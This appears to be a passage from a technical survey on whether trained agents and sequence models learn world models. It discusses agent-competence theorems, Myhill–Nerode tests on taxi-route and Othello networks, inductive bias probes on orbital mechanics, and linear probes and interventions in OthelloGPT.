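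These choices can still contain some information, since they show which action is at least as likely as the others to lead to a given set of states, but they don't show how large the probabilities are. The longer goals do, because the first push is a bet on later events that it doesn't affect. The agent has to compare the chance that a push succeeds with the chance that the same push fails, instead of comparing two different pushes.

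### Changes in the environment

In an earlier theorem from 2024, Richens and Everitt required an agent to cope with changes to its environment instead of new goals. Richens and colleagues say the theorem shows that an agent that can adapt to a large enough set of such changes must have learned a causal model of the environment.

Adapting to changes in the environment requires more knowledge than achieving new goals in a fixed one. Suppose each state consists of a person's exercise and fitness at one moment. An agent can plan well if it knows how likely each combination is after each action, even if it doesn't know whether exercise causes fitness or the reverse. It needs to know which causes which only when someone changes the environment, for example by setting everyone's exercise level directly.

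*What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (Yamin, Deka and colleagues, 2026) considers an agent that knows its goal but not which of several environments it is in. For example, two versions of the slippery line might look identical even though the controls are reversed in one of them. To get from position 3 to position 5, the walker has to take opposite actions in the two versions. An agent that does nearly as well as possible in both must therefore remember something that distinguishes them, such as what happened when it last pushed.

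This theorem shows only that the memory separates environments that call for different actions. To recover the transition probabilities from memory, Yamin and colleagues also assume that the memory is enough to predict the value of each action for a set of goals that test one-step predictions. That assumption nearly amounts to the conclusion, so the result about separating environments is more informative.

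### Random choices and hidden states

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that choose at random. The extended theorem requires δ to be below 0.5, because an agent that tosses a coin satisfies the condition with δ = 0.5 on either-or goals without having learned anything. The two ways of achieving such a goal have probabilities that add up to 1, so this agent succeeds half the time, which is always at least half of the best possible success rate. For P = 0.5, δ = 0.1 and a depth of 51, Cifuentes's error bound is about 0.19, compared with 0.105 for deterministic agents.

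The extended theorem also covers agents that can't see the full state, including agents that see nothing. This is possible because the goals still refer to the true states, so an agent can achieve one without noticing. A blind agent that pushes at random will eventually have made 25 rightward pushes from position 3. The only decision that matters is its first, and Cifuentes points out that the agent needs only P and some arithmetic to make it. If the goals referred to what the agent observes, a blind agent could be optimal without knowing anything about the underlying states.

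Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, replaces the worst case over goals with an average and treats prediction as betting. Suppose an event has probability p, the agent bets for or against it, and w is the probability that it makes the worse bet. If m is the distance between p and one half, then

δ = w · 4m / (1 + 2m)

Suppose an agent bets on whether an event with a probability of 0.8 will happen, and makes the worse bet a fraction w of the time. Its regret, measured as the shortfall from the best possible success rate divided by that rate, is 0.75w. An average regret of 0.03 on such bets means the agent makes the worse bet 4 percent of the time. If the probability is 0.51, always making the worse bet lowers the success rate by less than 4 percent of the best rate, so low regret on these bets is weak evidence that the agent can tell which bet is better.

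Even perfect bets for or against an event don't reveal its exact probability, since the same bet is best whether the chance of rain is 60 or 90 percent. Nayebi shows that the probability can be recovered if the agent can choose between betting on the event and entering a lottery with a known chance of winning. Varying that chance reveals the probability, much as varying k does. With ten lotteries whose chances of winning are evenly spaced, and an average regret of 0.005, the mean squared error of the recovered probabilities is at most 0.0125, or a typical error of about 0.11.

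The randomly moving walker from the beginning shows why the lotteries matter. Its chance of moving right is one in three at position 4 and zero at position 5. Betting against a move to the right is best in both cases, so an agent can bet perfectly without distinguishing the two positions. If the agent must instead choose between betting on a move to the right and taking a lottery with a one-in-five chance of winning, it should bet on the move at position 4 and take the lottery at position 5. After three moves to the right, an agent that relies on a table of three-move runs estimates the chance of another at one in six, so it takes the lottery at both positions. At position 4, its success rate is then 40 percent below the best possible.

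Nayebi also proves that this kind of competence doesn't determine the answers to counterfactual questions. Suppose the walker has two buttons, and each moves it with probability one half. The transition probabilities are the same whether the buttons would always work on the same occasions or each would work only when the other wouldn't. So if one button has just worked, we can't tell from those probabilities whether the other would have worked too.

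### From transition probabilities to understanding

Richens and colleagues prove that anyone who has the agent's policy can work out how the environment behaves. They say explicitly that the theorem does not show that the agent uses this information to plan, or what the agent knows in any deeper sense. A table with the right answers to the 1,300 questions, and simple instructions for bringing the walker back to each position, would pass the test. Anyone with the table could recover the transition probabilities, but most people would not say that the table understood the walker.

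A sceptic could also object that the goals amount to questions about the transition probabilities. Choosing correctly between "at most 14 successes" and "more than 14 successes" is hardly different from stating that P is above or below a certain value, so it is unsurprising that an agent which always chooses correctly must have the probabilities somewhere. Richens and colleagues expect that other sets of simple tasks would also be sufficient, and finding a natural set would make the theorem much more interesting. But all such results are limited because, as Nayebi states, no theorem can guarantee that an agent makes distinctions that its goals never test.

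Competence is still better evidence here than it was for the good regulator. A constant policy can't do well on these goals unless the environment is degenerate, and the agent's choices encode the true probabilities rather than beliefs that an observer attributes to the agent. Transition probabilities can also be used to answer some of the what-if questions that matter in Grimm's account of understanding, such as what would follow from an action the agent might never take. They can't be used to explain why the ground is slippery or to predict what would happen on a line with six positions.

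The goals also reveal part of the structure. They refer to position 3 and position 4, so the agent and the researcher both start with the right list of states. A model that is given only the walker's moves has to learn that positions matter. Richens and colleagues leave open what an agent would have to learn about hidden states to be equally flexible.

The assumption about competence is also demanding. In a realistic environment, there will almost always be some goal of depth 51 at which an agent fails completely, and one such failure makes δ equal to 1. The proof needs only the either-or goals, and Nayebi's version needs only a low average regret on them. Both still require the agent's regret on those goals to be low, and doing well on ordinary tasks doesn't establish that.

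### From agents to predictors

A predictor trained on i.i.d. samples has only one task, so none of these theorems applies to it directly. The easiest way to connect the two is to have a program place Nayebi's bets using the predictor's probabilities. The program bets on an event when the predictor gives it a higher probability than the lottery's chance of winning, and takes the lottery otherwise. The program has low regret over all the lotteries only if the predicted probabilities are accurate.

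For bets on the next move, this adds nothing, because we could already read the probabilities from the predictor. Bets on later moves are more demanding, but a program can compute their probabilities by multiplying next-move predictions. Those predictions must be accurate after every history that the bets involve, including unusual ones that barely affect the average loss. A low training loss is therefore not enough evidence to apply the theorems to predictors.

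A second requirement concerns actions, because the transition probabilities describe what happens when an agent does something. Passive samples may therefore not be enough to learn them. Richens and colleagues' agents learned from random actions instead. A predictor can learn the transition probabilities without acting itself if it has enough i.i.d. samples of a state, a random action and the next state. A planning program could then use its predictions to achieve goals, although the competence would come partly from the planner.

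Language models need no separate planner, because people can describe a goal in the prompt and ask for an action. A researcher could run the extraction procedure on a language model by describing the slippery line and offering the model the either-or goals. The prompt would determine what the choices test. If it gives the 60 percent chance that a push works, the choices test whether the model can do the arithmetic. If it lists the results of past pushes, they test how well the model learns from examples. The choices are evidence about what the model learned in training only if the prompt omits the probability and the training data covered the environment.

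## How can behaviour show whether a trained model uses the structure?

Unlike the agents of Richens and colleagues, a network trained on the walker's moves doesn't start with a list of states. But we can say that two histories lead to the same state if exactly the same continuations are possible after both. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) turns this definition into a test that needs only the true rules and the model's output probabilities.

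### Same state, same continuations

On the five-position line, the histories "right" and "right, right, left" both end at position 2, so the same continuations are legal after both. A test that looks only at the next move can't distinguish position 2 from position 3, because all three moves are legal at both. Longer continuations can distinguish them, since two lefts in a row are legal from position 3 but not from position 2, and the reverse is true of three rights in a row.

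By the Myhill–Nerode theorem, this works for any source whose rules need only finitely many states. If we group histories that allow the same continuations, the groups are the states of the smallest machine that can check whether a sequence is legal. For any two states, some continuation is legal from one but not the other, though it may be long.

A model that allowed exactly the legal next tokens after every history would also allow exactly the legal sequences, so it would have recovered the rules completely. Being almost right about the next token shows much less. Vafa and colleagues imagine a game in which two players drop discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000, until the board is full. A program that always gives each column a probability of one seventh keeps no record of the board, yet in more than 99 percent of board states no column is full, so all its moves are legal.

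To detect such programs, they compare longer continuations. A model accepts a continuation if it gives every token a probability above some threshold, usually 0.01. The boundary between two states consists of the continuations that are legal from one state but not the other, and that separate them only at the last token. For example, two lefts belong to the boundary between positions 3 and 2, but two lefts followed by a stay don't, because the two lefts already separate the positions.

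The compression test takes two histories that lead to the same state and checks whether the model accepts the same continuations after both. The distinction test takes two histories that lead to different states and calculates two scores:

- Recall is the share of the true boundary that the model accepts after one history and rejects after the other, as it should.
- Precision is the share of the model's own boundary that really is legal after one history and illegal after the other.

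A model can do well on the compression test and badly on the distinction test. For example, a table of three-move runs gives every possible move a probability well above 0.01, so it accepts every continuation after every history. It therefore gets a perfect score on the first test but has zero recall on the second.

### Taxi routes in Manhattan

Vafa and colleagues applied these tests to networks that had learned to give directions in Manhattan. Their map had 4,580 intersections and 9,846 stretches of street. The networks did not receive the map. They learned from sequences that each contained a starting point, a destination and a list of compass directions. One network was trained on shortest routes, another on routes that were shortest after randomly changing the distances to imitate traffic, and a third on random walks.

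Nearly all the routes that the networks produced for new pairs of intersections were legal, and the network trained on shortest routes found the shortest one 97 percent of the time. The results of the other tests were much worse:

| Training routes | Legal routes | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall | Legal routes with detours |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shortest | 99% | 10% | 35% | 20% | 8% |
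| Shortest with traffic | 96% | 5% | 37% | 24% | 3% |
| Random walks | 99% | 50% | 99% | 100% | 100% |

For the last column, the researchers gave each turn a 10 percent chance of being replaced by a random legal one, always leaving some way to reach the destination. Even a 1 percent chance of a detour at each turn reduced the shortest-route network's share of legal routes from 99 to 69 percent. For the random-walk network, 97 percent of routes were still legal when half of its turns were detours.

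The compression test is strict. The researchers sampled 30 continuations after one history, and the network failed if it rejected even one of them after the other history. The random-walk network failed for half of the states. It scored 100 percent when they compared only the next turn, so the longer continuations revealed errors that a next-token test had missed.

The researchers also reconstructed a map from each network's routes. They asked for routes between 6,400 random pairs of intersections, and whenever a route included an impossible turn, a program added the street that made the largest number of the following turns legal. The random-walk network's map included streets labelled northwest that ran east, and streets that could exist only as flyovers. Correct routes with random errors inserted at the same rate gave a map much closer to the real one, so the network's errors were not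 isolated. The network could still have had a mostly correct map and lost track of the current intersection, since one such mistake could make many later turns wrong.

The tests are partly unfair to the two networks trained on shortest routes. The tests count every legal turn as a valid continuation, but a good predictor of shortest routes should give almost no probability to turns that make the route longer. The histories in the tests are also random walks, which rarely occur among shortest routes, so the training data don't determine what should follow them.

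The random-walk network is a fairer case, and it fails only partly. With a threshold of 0.0001 instead of 0.01, it scores 79 percent on compression, 100 percent on distinction precision and 97 percent on recall. As Vafa and colleagues point out, no threshold they tried gives it a perfect score. At 0.000001, for example, compression rises to 99 percent but recall falls to 11 percent.

The choice of training routes mattered more than their number. The network trained on random walks received about 39 times as many tokens as the one trained on shortest routes, but the network trained on routes with traffic received 14 times as many and did no better than the shortest-route network. Random walks include the unusual turns and indirect routes that detours produce, so a network has to predict what follows them to achieve a low loss.

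### Networks that pass

Vafa and colleagues also tested two networks that Li, Hopkins and colleagues had trained to predict moves in the board game Othello. The one trained on championship games scored 0 percent on compression and 27 percent on distinction recall. Championship players avoid bad moves, so their games, like shortest routes, cover only some of what the rules allow. The network trained on synthetic games scored 98 and 100 percent, and 97 percent of its games remained legal when a tenth of its moves were detours. So a network trained only to predict the next token can learn to treat histories almost exactly as the rules require.

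Language models from 2024 did much worse on logic puzzles about who sits in which of three seats. GPT-4 solved every puzzle that had a unique solution. But when two sets of clues left the same seatings open, it usually accepted some further clue after one set and rejected it after the other, so it passed the compression test only 21 percent of the time. The best of the eight models passed 53 percent of the time. These models are now far behind the leading ones, so their scores are mainly evidence that a model can solve a puzzle without reliably tracking its possible solutions. *Tracking World States with Language Models* (2025) uses a related test for chess, which compares the legal moves in the position a model predicts with those in the true position.

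### The inductive bias probe

The taxi and Othello tests examine the predictions of a network that has finished training, whereas the inductive bias probe, which Vafa and colleagues published in 2025, examines how the network learns new tasks. The no-free-lunch theorem implies that no learner extrapolates well on every possible function, so each one does better on the functions it tends to fit. A network that has learned the walker's positions should tend to fit functions of position when it is trained on a few examples of a new task.

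For the walker, the probe works as follows:

1. Toss a coin for each position to give it a label, 0 or 1.
2. Label 100 histories according to the positions they lead to, and fine-tune a copy of the network on them.
3. Record the copy's answers for a fixed set of other histories.
4. Repeat this 100 times, starting each time from the original network with new random labels.

The probe doesn't score the answers as right or wrong, because a small data set may leave some states without a label. It compares the answers for pairs of histories instead. Let m_D(x) be the network's answer for history x after fine-tuning on data set D, and let φ(x) be the position to which x leads. The two scores measure the network's inductive bias towards respecting states (R-IB) and towards distinguishing them (D-IB):

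R-IB = Pr(m_D(x) = m_D(x′) | φ(x) = φ(x′))

D-IB = 1 − Pr(m_D(x) = m_D(x′) | φ(x) ≠ φ(x′))

The probabilities are over pairs of histories and data sets. Suppose, for example, that we fine-tune a network four times and that its answers always turn out to depend only on the last move:

| History | Position | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Answer 3 | Answer 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| right | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
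| right, right, left | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| right, right | 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| right, right, right, left | 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Histories that lead to the same position get the same answer only in the second and fourth rounds, so R-IB is 0.5. Four pairs of histories lead to different positions, which makes 16 comparisons over the four rounds. The answers agree in 12 of them, so D-IB is 1 − 12/16 = 0.25.

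A learner that used the positions perfectly would have an R-IB of 1 and a D-IB of 0.5, because two positions get the same random label half the time. A learner that always answered 0 would also have an R-IB of 1, but its D-IB would be 0. Vafa and colleagues rescale their published scores so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. For numerical outputs, they measure how well a learner's answer for one input predicts its answer for another, and compare the result with that of an "oracle", a learner that receives the true states.

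### Grouping states by their next moves

Vafa and colleagues tried the probe on five types of network, each with and without earlier training on sequences of moves. The table gives the rescaled scores for a transformer and for an LSTM, which is a recurrent network, meaning that it reads a sequence one token at a time and carries a summary forward:

| Network | Walker R-IB | Walker D-IB | Othello R-IB | Othello D-IB |
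| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Transformer, untrained | 0.27 | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| Transformer, trained | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| LSTM, untrained | 0.46 | 0.72 | 0.44 | 0.68 |
| LSTM, trained | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.56 | 0.61 |

All the trained networks' top predictions for the walker were legal, but a program that always outputs "stay" also makes only legal predictions. Training raised R-IB on the walker for all five types of network, so they had learned something about positions. In Othello, training left the transformer's R-IB almost unchanged and lowered its D-IB.

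The networks tended to mistakenly treat different boards alike when the same next moves were legal on both. The trained transformer's D-IB was 0.46 for pairs of different boards with the same legal moves and 0.63 for pairs with different legal moves. On the walker, it was 0.63 for pairs among positions 2, 3 and 4, where all moves are legal, and 0.71 for other pairs. All five types of network showed the same tendency in both settings. When the researchers fine-tuned a network to reproduce the whole board, it often got squares wrong but still produced a board with the right legal moves.

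This grouping resembles the Myhill–Nerode definition of a state, except that it compares only the next move instead of every continuation. The best prediction for the next move is also the same at positions 2, 3 and 4, so only the loss on later moves trains a network to separate them. A transformer can reread the whole sequence before each prediction, so it may not need to work out the position until a prediction depends on it. An LSTM can't reread the sequence, so its running summary has to include the position. This may be why the transformer did worse on the walker than the other four types, all of which carry a summary forward.

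A network that scores low on the probe can still have learned something useful about the board. In another experiment, Vafa and colleagues trained networks to report whether there were more black or white pieces at each point in a game. A transformer that had first learned to predict moves was 96 percent accurate, compared with 75 percent for one that had not. They report that scores on the probe correlate with performance on such tasks, but the relationship is loose. Of the five trained networks, the simplest recurrent one had the highest D-IB in Othello and the lowest accuracy at counting pieces.

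### Planets without gravity

In the best-known use of the probe, Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on ten million simulated solar systems, or 20 billion tokens. Each sequence listed the positions of a star and its planets at regular intervals. The transformer's predictions for new solar systems accounted for more than 99.99 percent of the variation in position (R² above 0.9999).

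In Newtonian mechanics, the masses, relative positions and relative velocities determine how the planets move. The researchers fine-tuned the network on 100 small data sets in which the output was a simple function of these quantities. The network often gave similar answers for very different states and different answers for similar ones.

They then asked for the force on each planet. Newton's law gives its size as

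F = G · m₁m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses, r is the distance between the planet and the star, and G is a constant. After fine-tuning on 1 percent of the true forces in our own solar system, the network predicted the rest poorly. After fine-tuning on thousands of other solar systems, its predictions of the force's size were no better explained by Newton's law. A program that searches for simple formulas found a different one in each of five samples of the predictions. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which doesn't even depend on the distance. A simple nearest-neighbour learner that received the true states did well enough for the same program to recover Newton's law from all five samples.

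Vafa and colleagues' experiment shows that the network fails to apply Newton's law, but it doesn't support their conclusion that the network behaves as if it constructs a different law for each sample. All five samples came from one fine-tuned network and one test set, so a single function produced all the predictions. A formula-searching program always returns some formula, and we would expect five unrelated ones if no simple formula fits the predictions.

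The comparison with the nearest-neighbour learner is also uneven, because only that learner receives the masses. A planet's path around a much heavier star hardly depends on the planet's own mass, so its positions don't reveal the size of the force on it. The researchers reduced this problem by including two of the true forces from each test system in the fine-tuning data. They also repeated the experiment with pairs of bodies of similar mass, whose movements reveal the masses. The resulting formula was still wrong, so missing information can't be the whole explanation.

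They ran a smaller test on three large language models from 2025: o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each prompt listed 450 positions of a planet and ten numbers, and asked for the missing numbers without explaining that the numbers were the sizes of forces. Most of the answers were poor. The test measures both whether a model guesses that gravity is relevant and whether it can apply Newton's law, which all three could certainly state. The experiment covered only five solar systems, and the leading models of late 2026 are much stronger. The full probe would be expensive to run on such models, and outsiders can't freely fine-tune the proprietary ones.

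### Ellipses and forces

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, trace the failure to choices about the learner. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin its own token, so the network began training with no information about which bins were next to each other. Liu and colleagues tried to recover each token's coordinate from a weighted sum of its internal values in the trained network. The best fit had an R² of only about 0.86, and a circular orbit came out as four fuzzy clouds. Without accurate positions, a network can't calculate distances or the forces that depend on them.

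More data helps, but slowly. In experiments on simple waves with D training tokens and V bins, the error in the map followed

1 − R² ≈ 0.52 · V^1.33 / D^1.15

so doubling the number of bins requires about 2.2 times as much data for an equally good map.

Liu and colleagues therefore gave the network the coordinates as ordinary numbers. But when the network predicts a long stretch of an orbit, each prediction becomes an input for the next, and small errors grow until the planet crashes into the star or flies away. They fixed this by adding random noise to the past positions during training, which taught the network to predict well from slightly wrong inputs. With the right amount of noise, networks that used numbers beat those that used tokens at every amount of data tested.

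These networks learned different things depending on how many past positions they received. With 100, a weighted sum of their internal activity recovered the size, shape and orientation of the orbit's ellipse almost perfectly (R² of about 0.998), but the force less well (about 0.9). With only two, it recovered the force almost perfectly (0.999) and the ellipse less well (about 0.9).

Two positions are enough because Newton's laws don't require a longer history. For a short time step Δt, the next position is approximately

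r_{t+1} ≈ 2r_t − r_{t−1} + a_t(Δt)²

where a_t is the acceleration, which is proportional to the force. This also makes the result less surprising. Rearranging the formula gives the acceleration as a weighted sum of the two input positions and the predicted one. A weighted sum could therefore recover the direction of the force, at least roughly, from almost any network that predicts well from two positions.

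Liu and colleagues answer a somewhat different question from the original experiment. They show that a network encodes the force, but they didn't fine-tune it on new tasks, whereas the inductive bias probe does. Their data are also simpler, with one star of fixed strength at the centre and no masses to infer. Still, their results give good reason to doubt that the original failure shows a general limit of learning from samples. That failure may be mostly due to the tokens and the long context.

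Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026) tested new tasks in *Where Structure Enters a World Model*. They kept the 7,000 bins, next-token prediction and a network of about 109 million parameters. After fine-tuning on 25 true forces per orbit, they measured how well the predicted directions matched the real ones, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 means the two are at right angles. The plain network averaged 0.34. The average rose to 0.54 for a network that predicted each planet's movement relative to its star and had an extra training objective about how its internal activity changes over time. So predicting tokens doesn't rule out progress, although 0.54 is far from 1 and comes from a single training run.

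Their most accurate forecaster was another network, which had a built-in way of comparing bodies. Predictive accuracy was also a poor guide in Liu and colleagues' experiments, where networks with longer contexts predicted orbits better but encoded the force less accurately. Choosing between these networks by prediction error would therefore favour a Keplerian model over a Newtonian one.

Another check is whether predicted motion obeys conservation laws. In *Prediction Is Not Physics* (2026), a network predicted the motion of simple mechanical systems with a mean squared error of about 0.001, but the energy of its predicted systems varied at least 7,500 times as much as the true energy. The ratio is so large partly because the true energy barely varies. But the check needs no fine-tuning and can reveal mistakes that a small average error hides.

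### Is an ellipse part of the structure?

A network that fits ellipses has found more than a list of correlations. Freeborn argues that Kepler understood the orbits better once he could derive Tycho Brahe's tables of positions from a compact geometric model. *Why We Care About Understanding* (2026) makes a similar point in terms of compression, since Kepler could predict Venus's position on later days from a few observations.

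For an undisturbed planet around a known star, Kepler's description contains the same information as Newton's. The planet's position and velocity determine its ellipse, its place on the ellipse and its direction of travel, and those three determine its position and velocity. Both descriptions therefore distinguish the same states under the Myhill–Nerode definition, so no test that uses only undisturbed orbits could show that the ellipse is a mistake.

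Applying Newton's laws and fitting ellipses give different results when something disturbs the planet. If a passing spacecraft pushes it, Newton's laws determine the new orbit from the push, while someone who only knows how to fit ellipses has to wait for new observations. A network that fits its curve to 100 past positions would mix points from both orbits for a while. A network that uses two positions would have only the new orbit in its context after two steps. This would be the same kind of test as the taxi detours. Liu and colleagues speculate that force-based models should cope better with unfamiliar situations.

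A network that fits ellipses knows the structure of its source if the source produces only undisturbed orbits, but not if the source is gravity, which can also produce slingshots and collisions. The training samples don't determine which of these sources the network was supposed to learn.

### Facts that follow from other facts

Detkov and Thomson (2026), in *Do World Models Learn Global Understanding?*, propose a test in which each question has one right answer. Suppose a network learns that moving right from position 2 leads to position 3. If left always undoes right, then moving left from position 3 leads back to position 2. Detkov and Thomson built artificial worlds with 1,024 states and a rule of this kind, trained networks on 95 percent of the moves, and tested them on the rest, all of which followed from the rule and the training moves.

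The networks learned from paths of two moves. When the paths showed every state, the networks fitted the training data but did no better than chance on the missing moves. When the same paths hid the middle state, accuracy rose to an average of 96 percent across three kinds of rule. One likely reason is that a network that sees every state can memorise each move separately. If the middle state is hidden, the network has to use the result of the first move to work out the second.

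The training data alone don't determine the missing moves, because another world could contain all the same training moves and break the rule only at the missing ones. Success therefore depends on an inductive bias towards rules that hold everywhere, and hiding the middle state evidently strengthens it. Even then, networks never learned that repeating an action three, four or five times returns to the start. They also struggled with longer chains of inference. A transformer trained on paths of two moves got 95 percent of the missing moves right if they followed directly from the training data, but only 49 percent if another missing move had to be inferred first. Training on paths of four moves raised the second figure to 95 percent.

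Detkov and Thomson found the same contrast in language models with 270 million to 4 billion parameters, which they fine-tuned on facts about 512 renamed people. One version of the training text named everyone, as in "Dana's parent is Ines, whose parent is Vera". The other left out the person in the middle, as in "Dana's parent's parent is Vera". When asked for a grandparent, models trained on the first version were right about 1 percent of the time, and those trained on the second 73 percent. The second version nearly states the answer, which makes the question easier. But in an artificial world without such hints, networks trained with the middle state hidden still got 50 percent right, while those that had seen every state failed.

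Neither version taught the models to infer that Dana is Ines's child from the fact that Ines is Dana's parent. This inference is obvious to people, but going from a child to a parent and back may lead to a sibling, because parents in the data had 2.5 children on average. In an artificial world where every parent had one child, a network trained with hidden states was right 99 percent of the time. Accuracy dropped to 63 percent when parents had a 10 percent chance of a second child.

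## What do a model's internal representations add?

The taxi, Othello and planet tests evaluate a network by its outputs, sometimes after further training. Researchers can also look for the position, the board or the force in the network's activations, which are the numbers it computes between input and output.

### Probes and interventions

A probe is a simple predictor that a researcher trains to read a fact about the source from a network's activations. For the walker, the researcher would run the network on many histories, record the activations after each one, and fit a weighted sum of the activations to the position. If the same weights work on new histories, the activations contain the position in a form that is easy to read.

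A successful probe doesn't prove much by itself, because the probe may have computed the state of the game rather than read it from the activations. Melanie Mitchell points out in *LLMs and World Models, Part 2* that if the activations are just a compressed copy of the moves, a powerful enough probe could decode the moves and work out the state from them. Researchers therefore prefer weak probes, such as weighted sums, and try the same probe on an untrained network for comparison.

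The network also may not use what the probe finds. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg imagine activations with two parts, one of which contains an accurate model of the world, while only the other affects the output. A probe would succeed on the first part, even though deleting that part would not change the output.

An intervention can show whether the network uses the information. The researcher changes the activations so that the probe decodes a different state, lets the network finish its computation, and checks whether the output fits the new state. For example, when the walker is at position 5, a network that tracks its position should give almost no probability to another move right. If the researcher changes the encoded position to 4 and that probability rises to about one third, the network was using the position. Random damage to the activations would probably change the output too, but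 would be unlikely to produce the right output for position 4.

### When does a network have a world model?

Li, Viégas and Wattenberg build these precautions into a definition. Let w be the state of the world, α(w) the data that the network receives, and f₁(α(w)) its activations partway through the computation. Let φ(w) be a simplified description of the world, such as the walker's position. The activations contain a world model if some simple function g satisfies

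g(f₁(α(w))) = φ(w)

for every w, at least approximately. The researcher has to say beforehand which functions count as simple. The description φ must also be simple, or we could call anything in the activations a model of something.

Three further conditions make the finding more interesting:

- The model is *learned* if no equally simple function recovers φ(w) from the input. Counts of which words occur together already contain a rough map of the world, so finding a map inside a language model doesn't prove that training created it.
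- It is *emergent* if no simple function recovers φ(w) from the output. A network that has to report the walker's position will obviously contain the position.
- It is *causal* if the value of the model determines some aspect of the output, even when a researcher sets that value artificially. If it determines the whole output, it is causally complete.

Li, Viégas and Wattenberg apply their definition to a 2017 network that predicted the next character of Amazon reviews. One of its neurons indicated whether a review was positive or negative. In this case, φ is a human reader's judgement of the reviewer's opinion, and g reads the value of that neuron. The model is emergent, because the network outputs only probabilities for the next character. It is also causal, because the network wrote negative reviews when the researchers fixed the neuron at zero and positive ones when they fixed it at one.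 The model isn't causally complete, because knowing that a review is positive isn't enough to predict its next character.

Whether the network has learned a model of the writer's opinion depends on which functions count as simple. If a simple function may read only one character of the review, the neuron passes easily, because no single character reveals the opinion. But a weighted sum of word counts, with a positive weight for "excellent" and a negative one for "broken", would often get the opinion right. The neuron probably did better than word counts, since it predicted sentiment as well as the best systems of its time, but the margin is much smaller.

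The definition covers only the current state of the world, so a network can satisfy it without being able to predict what an action would do. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg leave that ability for later work.

### The Othello board

The best-known use of probes involves the game Othello. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on a 64-square board. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. A disc can change colour many times, so working out its current colour may require knowing most of the earlier moves.

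Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained an eight-layer transformer on 20 million random legal games of Othello, giving it only the names of the squares played. Its top prediction was an illegal move 0.01 percent of the time, compared with 93 percent before training. Memorisation can't explain this, because when the researchers removed all games that began with one particular opening move, out of four possible, from the training data, the error rate on all games was still only 0.02 percent.

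They then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Probes that used weighted sums of the network's activations were wrong at least 20 percent of the time, not much better than the roughly 27 percent on an untrained network. Probes that were themselves small neural networks were wrong only 1.7 percent of the time on the trained network, but about 26 percent on the untrained one. Mitchell was still unimpressed, because such probes are powerful enough to compute part of the answer themselves.

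The interventions were more convincing. Li, Hopkins and colleagues adjusted the activations until the probe classified one disc as having changed colour, then compared the network's top predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. They counted an error for each illegal move among the predictions and each legal move missing from them. The network averaged 0.12 errors per board, compared with 2.68 without the intervention. On altered boards that no legal game could produce, it averaged 0.06, compared with 2.59. The network can't have memorised the legal moves for those boards, since they never occur in training.

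In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) found that weighted sums do work if the probe uses different labels. The network encodes whether a disc belongs to the player whose turn it is or to the opponent, rather than whether it is black or white. Working out the colour requires combining this with whose turn it is, which a weighted sum can't do. With the new labels, the accuracy of weighted sums rose from 75 percent to as much as 99.6 percent. Mitchell reports that this result changed her mind, especially after she and her collaborators tried to disprove it and failed.

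Because the encoding was simpler, the researchers could change a disc's owner just by adding one fixed set of numbers to the activations at each layer. This produced 0.10 errors per board instead of 2.72. They could also erase a disc, with 0.02 errors.

Under Li, Viégas and Wattenberg's criteria, a representation of which squares are occupied doesn't count as a learned model, because occupancy is a weighted sum of the moves played. A representation of the discs' colours is a better candidate, because the colours depend on which discs each move trapped. The board representation clearly has a causal effect on the network's predictions, but it may not be causally complete, because the network may also have a shortcut that doesn't need the whole board. In the second half of a game, Nanda and colleagues often found the correct legal moves in an earlier layer than the correct board. A shortcut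 could work then because every empty square is more likely to be a legal move as the board fills up. The network still uses the board late in the game, since interventions at that stage reduced the errors from 1.99 to 0.11.

### Many small rules

A network can encode the right board without computing it the way a person would. Mitchell describes a 2024 study in which student researchers found that the network combines many rules, each for a small part of the board. One neuron responds if someone has just played A4 and both B4 and C4 are occupied. It then pushes the network towards treating B4, C4 and D4 as the opponent's. This rule is sometimes wrong, but other rules usually correct the mistake. Mitchell compares the result to Ptolemy's epicycles, and doubts that the network could easily adapt to a ten-by-ten board.

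Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025) automated the search for such rules in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*. They tried to predict each neuron's activity from the answers to at most four yes-or-no questions about the board and the latest move. In one of the layers that pick legal moves, these answers explained more than 70 percent of the variation in activity for 913 of the 2,048 neurons.

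They also switched off the neurons that respond to a particular line of discs, such as a diagonal that makes a certain move legal. Outside the centre of the board, the move's probability fell below a tenth of its original value in 34 percent of the positions where that line made the move legal, compared with 8 percent of the positions where a different line did. So the network uses these rules, but it must also have other mechanisms, because the probability usually stayed above a tenth of its original value.

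The model seems to hold only one copy of the board for these mechanisms to use, at least in a form that can be recovered with weighted sums. Singh and colleagues removed the part of the activations that their probe had used and trained a new probe on the rest. Accuracy fell from 99.4 percent with the original probe to 33 percent with the new one, which is chance for three options.

The local rules are partly a consequence of the network's design. A person would update the board after every move. Nanda and colleagues note that the network can't apply these updates one after another, because a game can have 60 moves and the network has only eight layers. But a person also knows that the same rule for trapping discs applies everywhere on the board, which the network hasn't learned. This is a good example of what Freeborn calls fractured understanding, in which a network relies on many locally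 reliable fragments instead of a few general principles.

### Beliefs about a hidden state

The moves in an Othello game determine the board exactly, but the output of many other sources leaves their state uncertain. Suppose an observer thinks the walker is equally likely to start at any of the five positions, and then sees it move right. The walker can't have started at position 5, and it is more likely to have started at position 1 than at 2, 3 or 4, because a move right has probability one half from position 1 and one third from the others. The observer should now give position 2 a probability of one third, and positions 3, 4 and 5 two ninths each.

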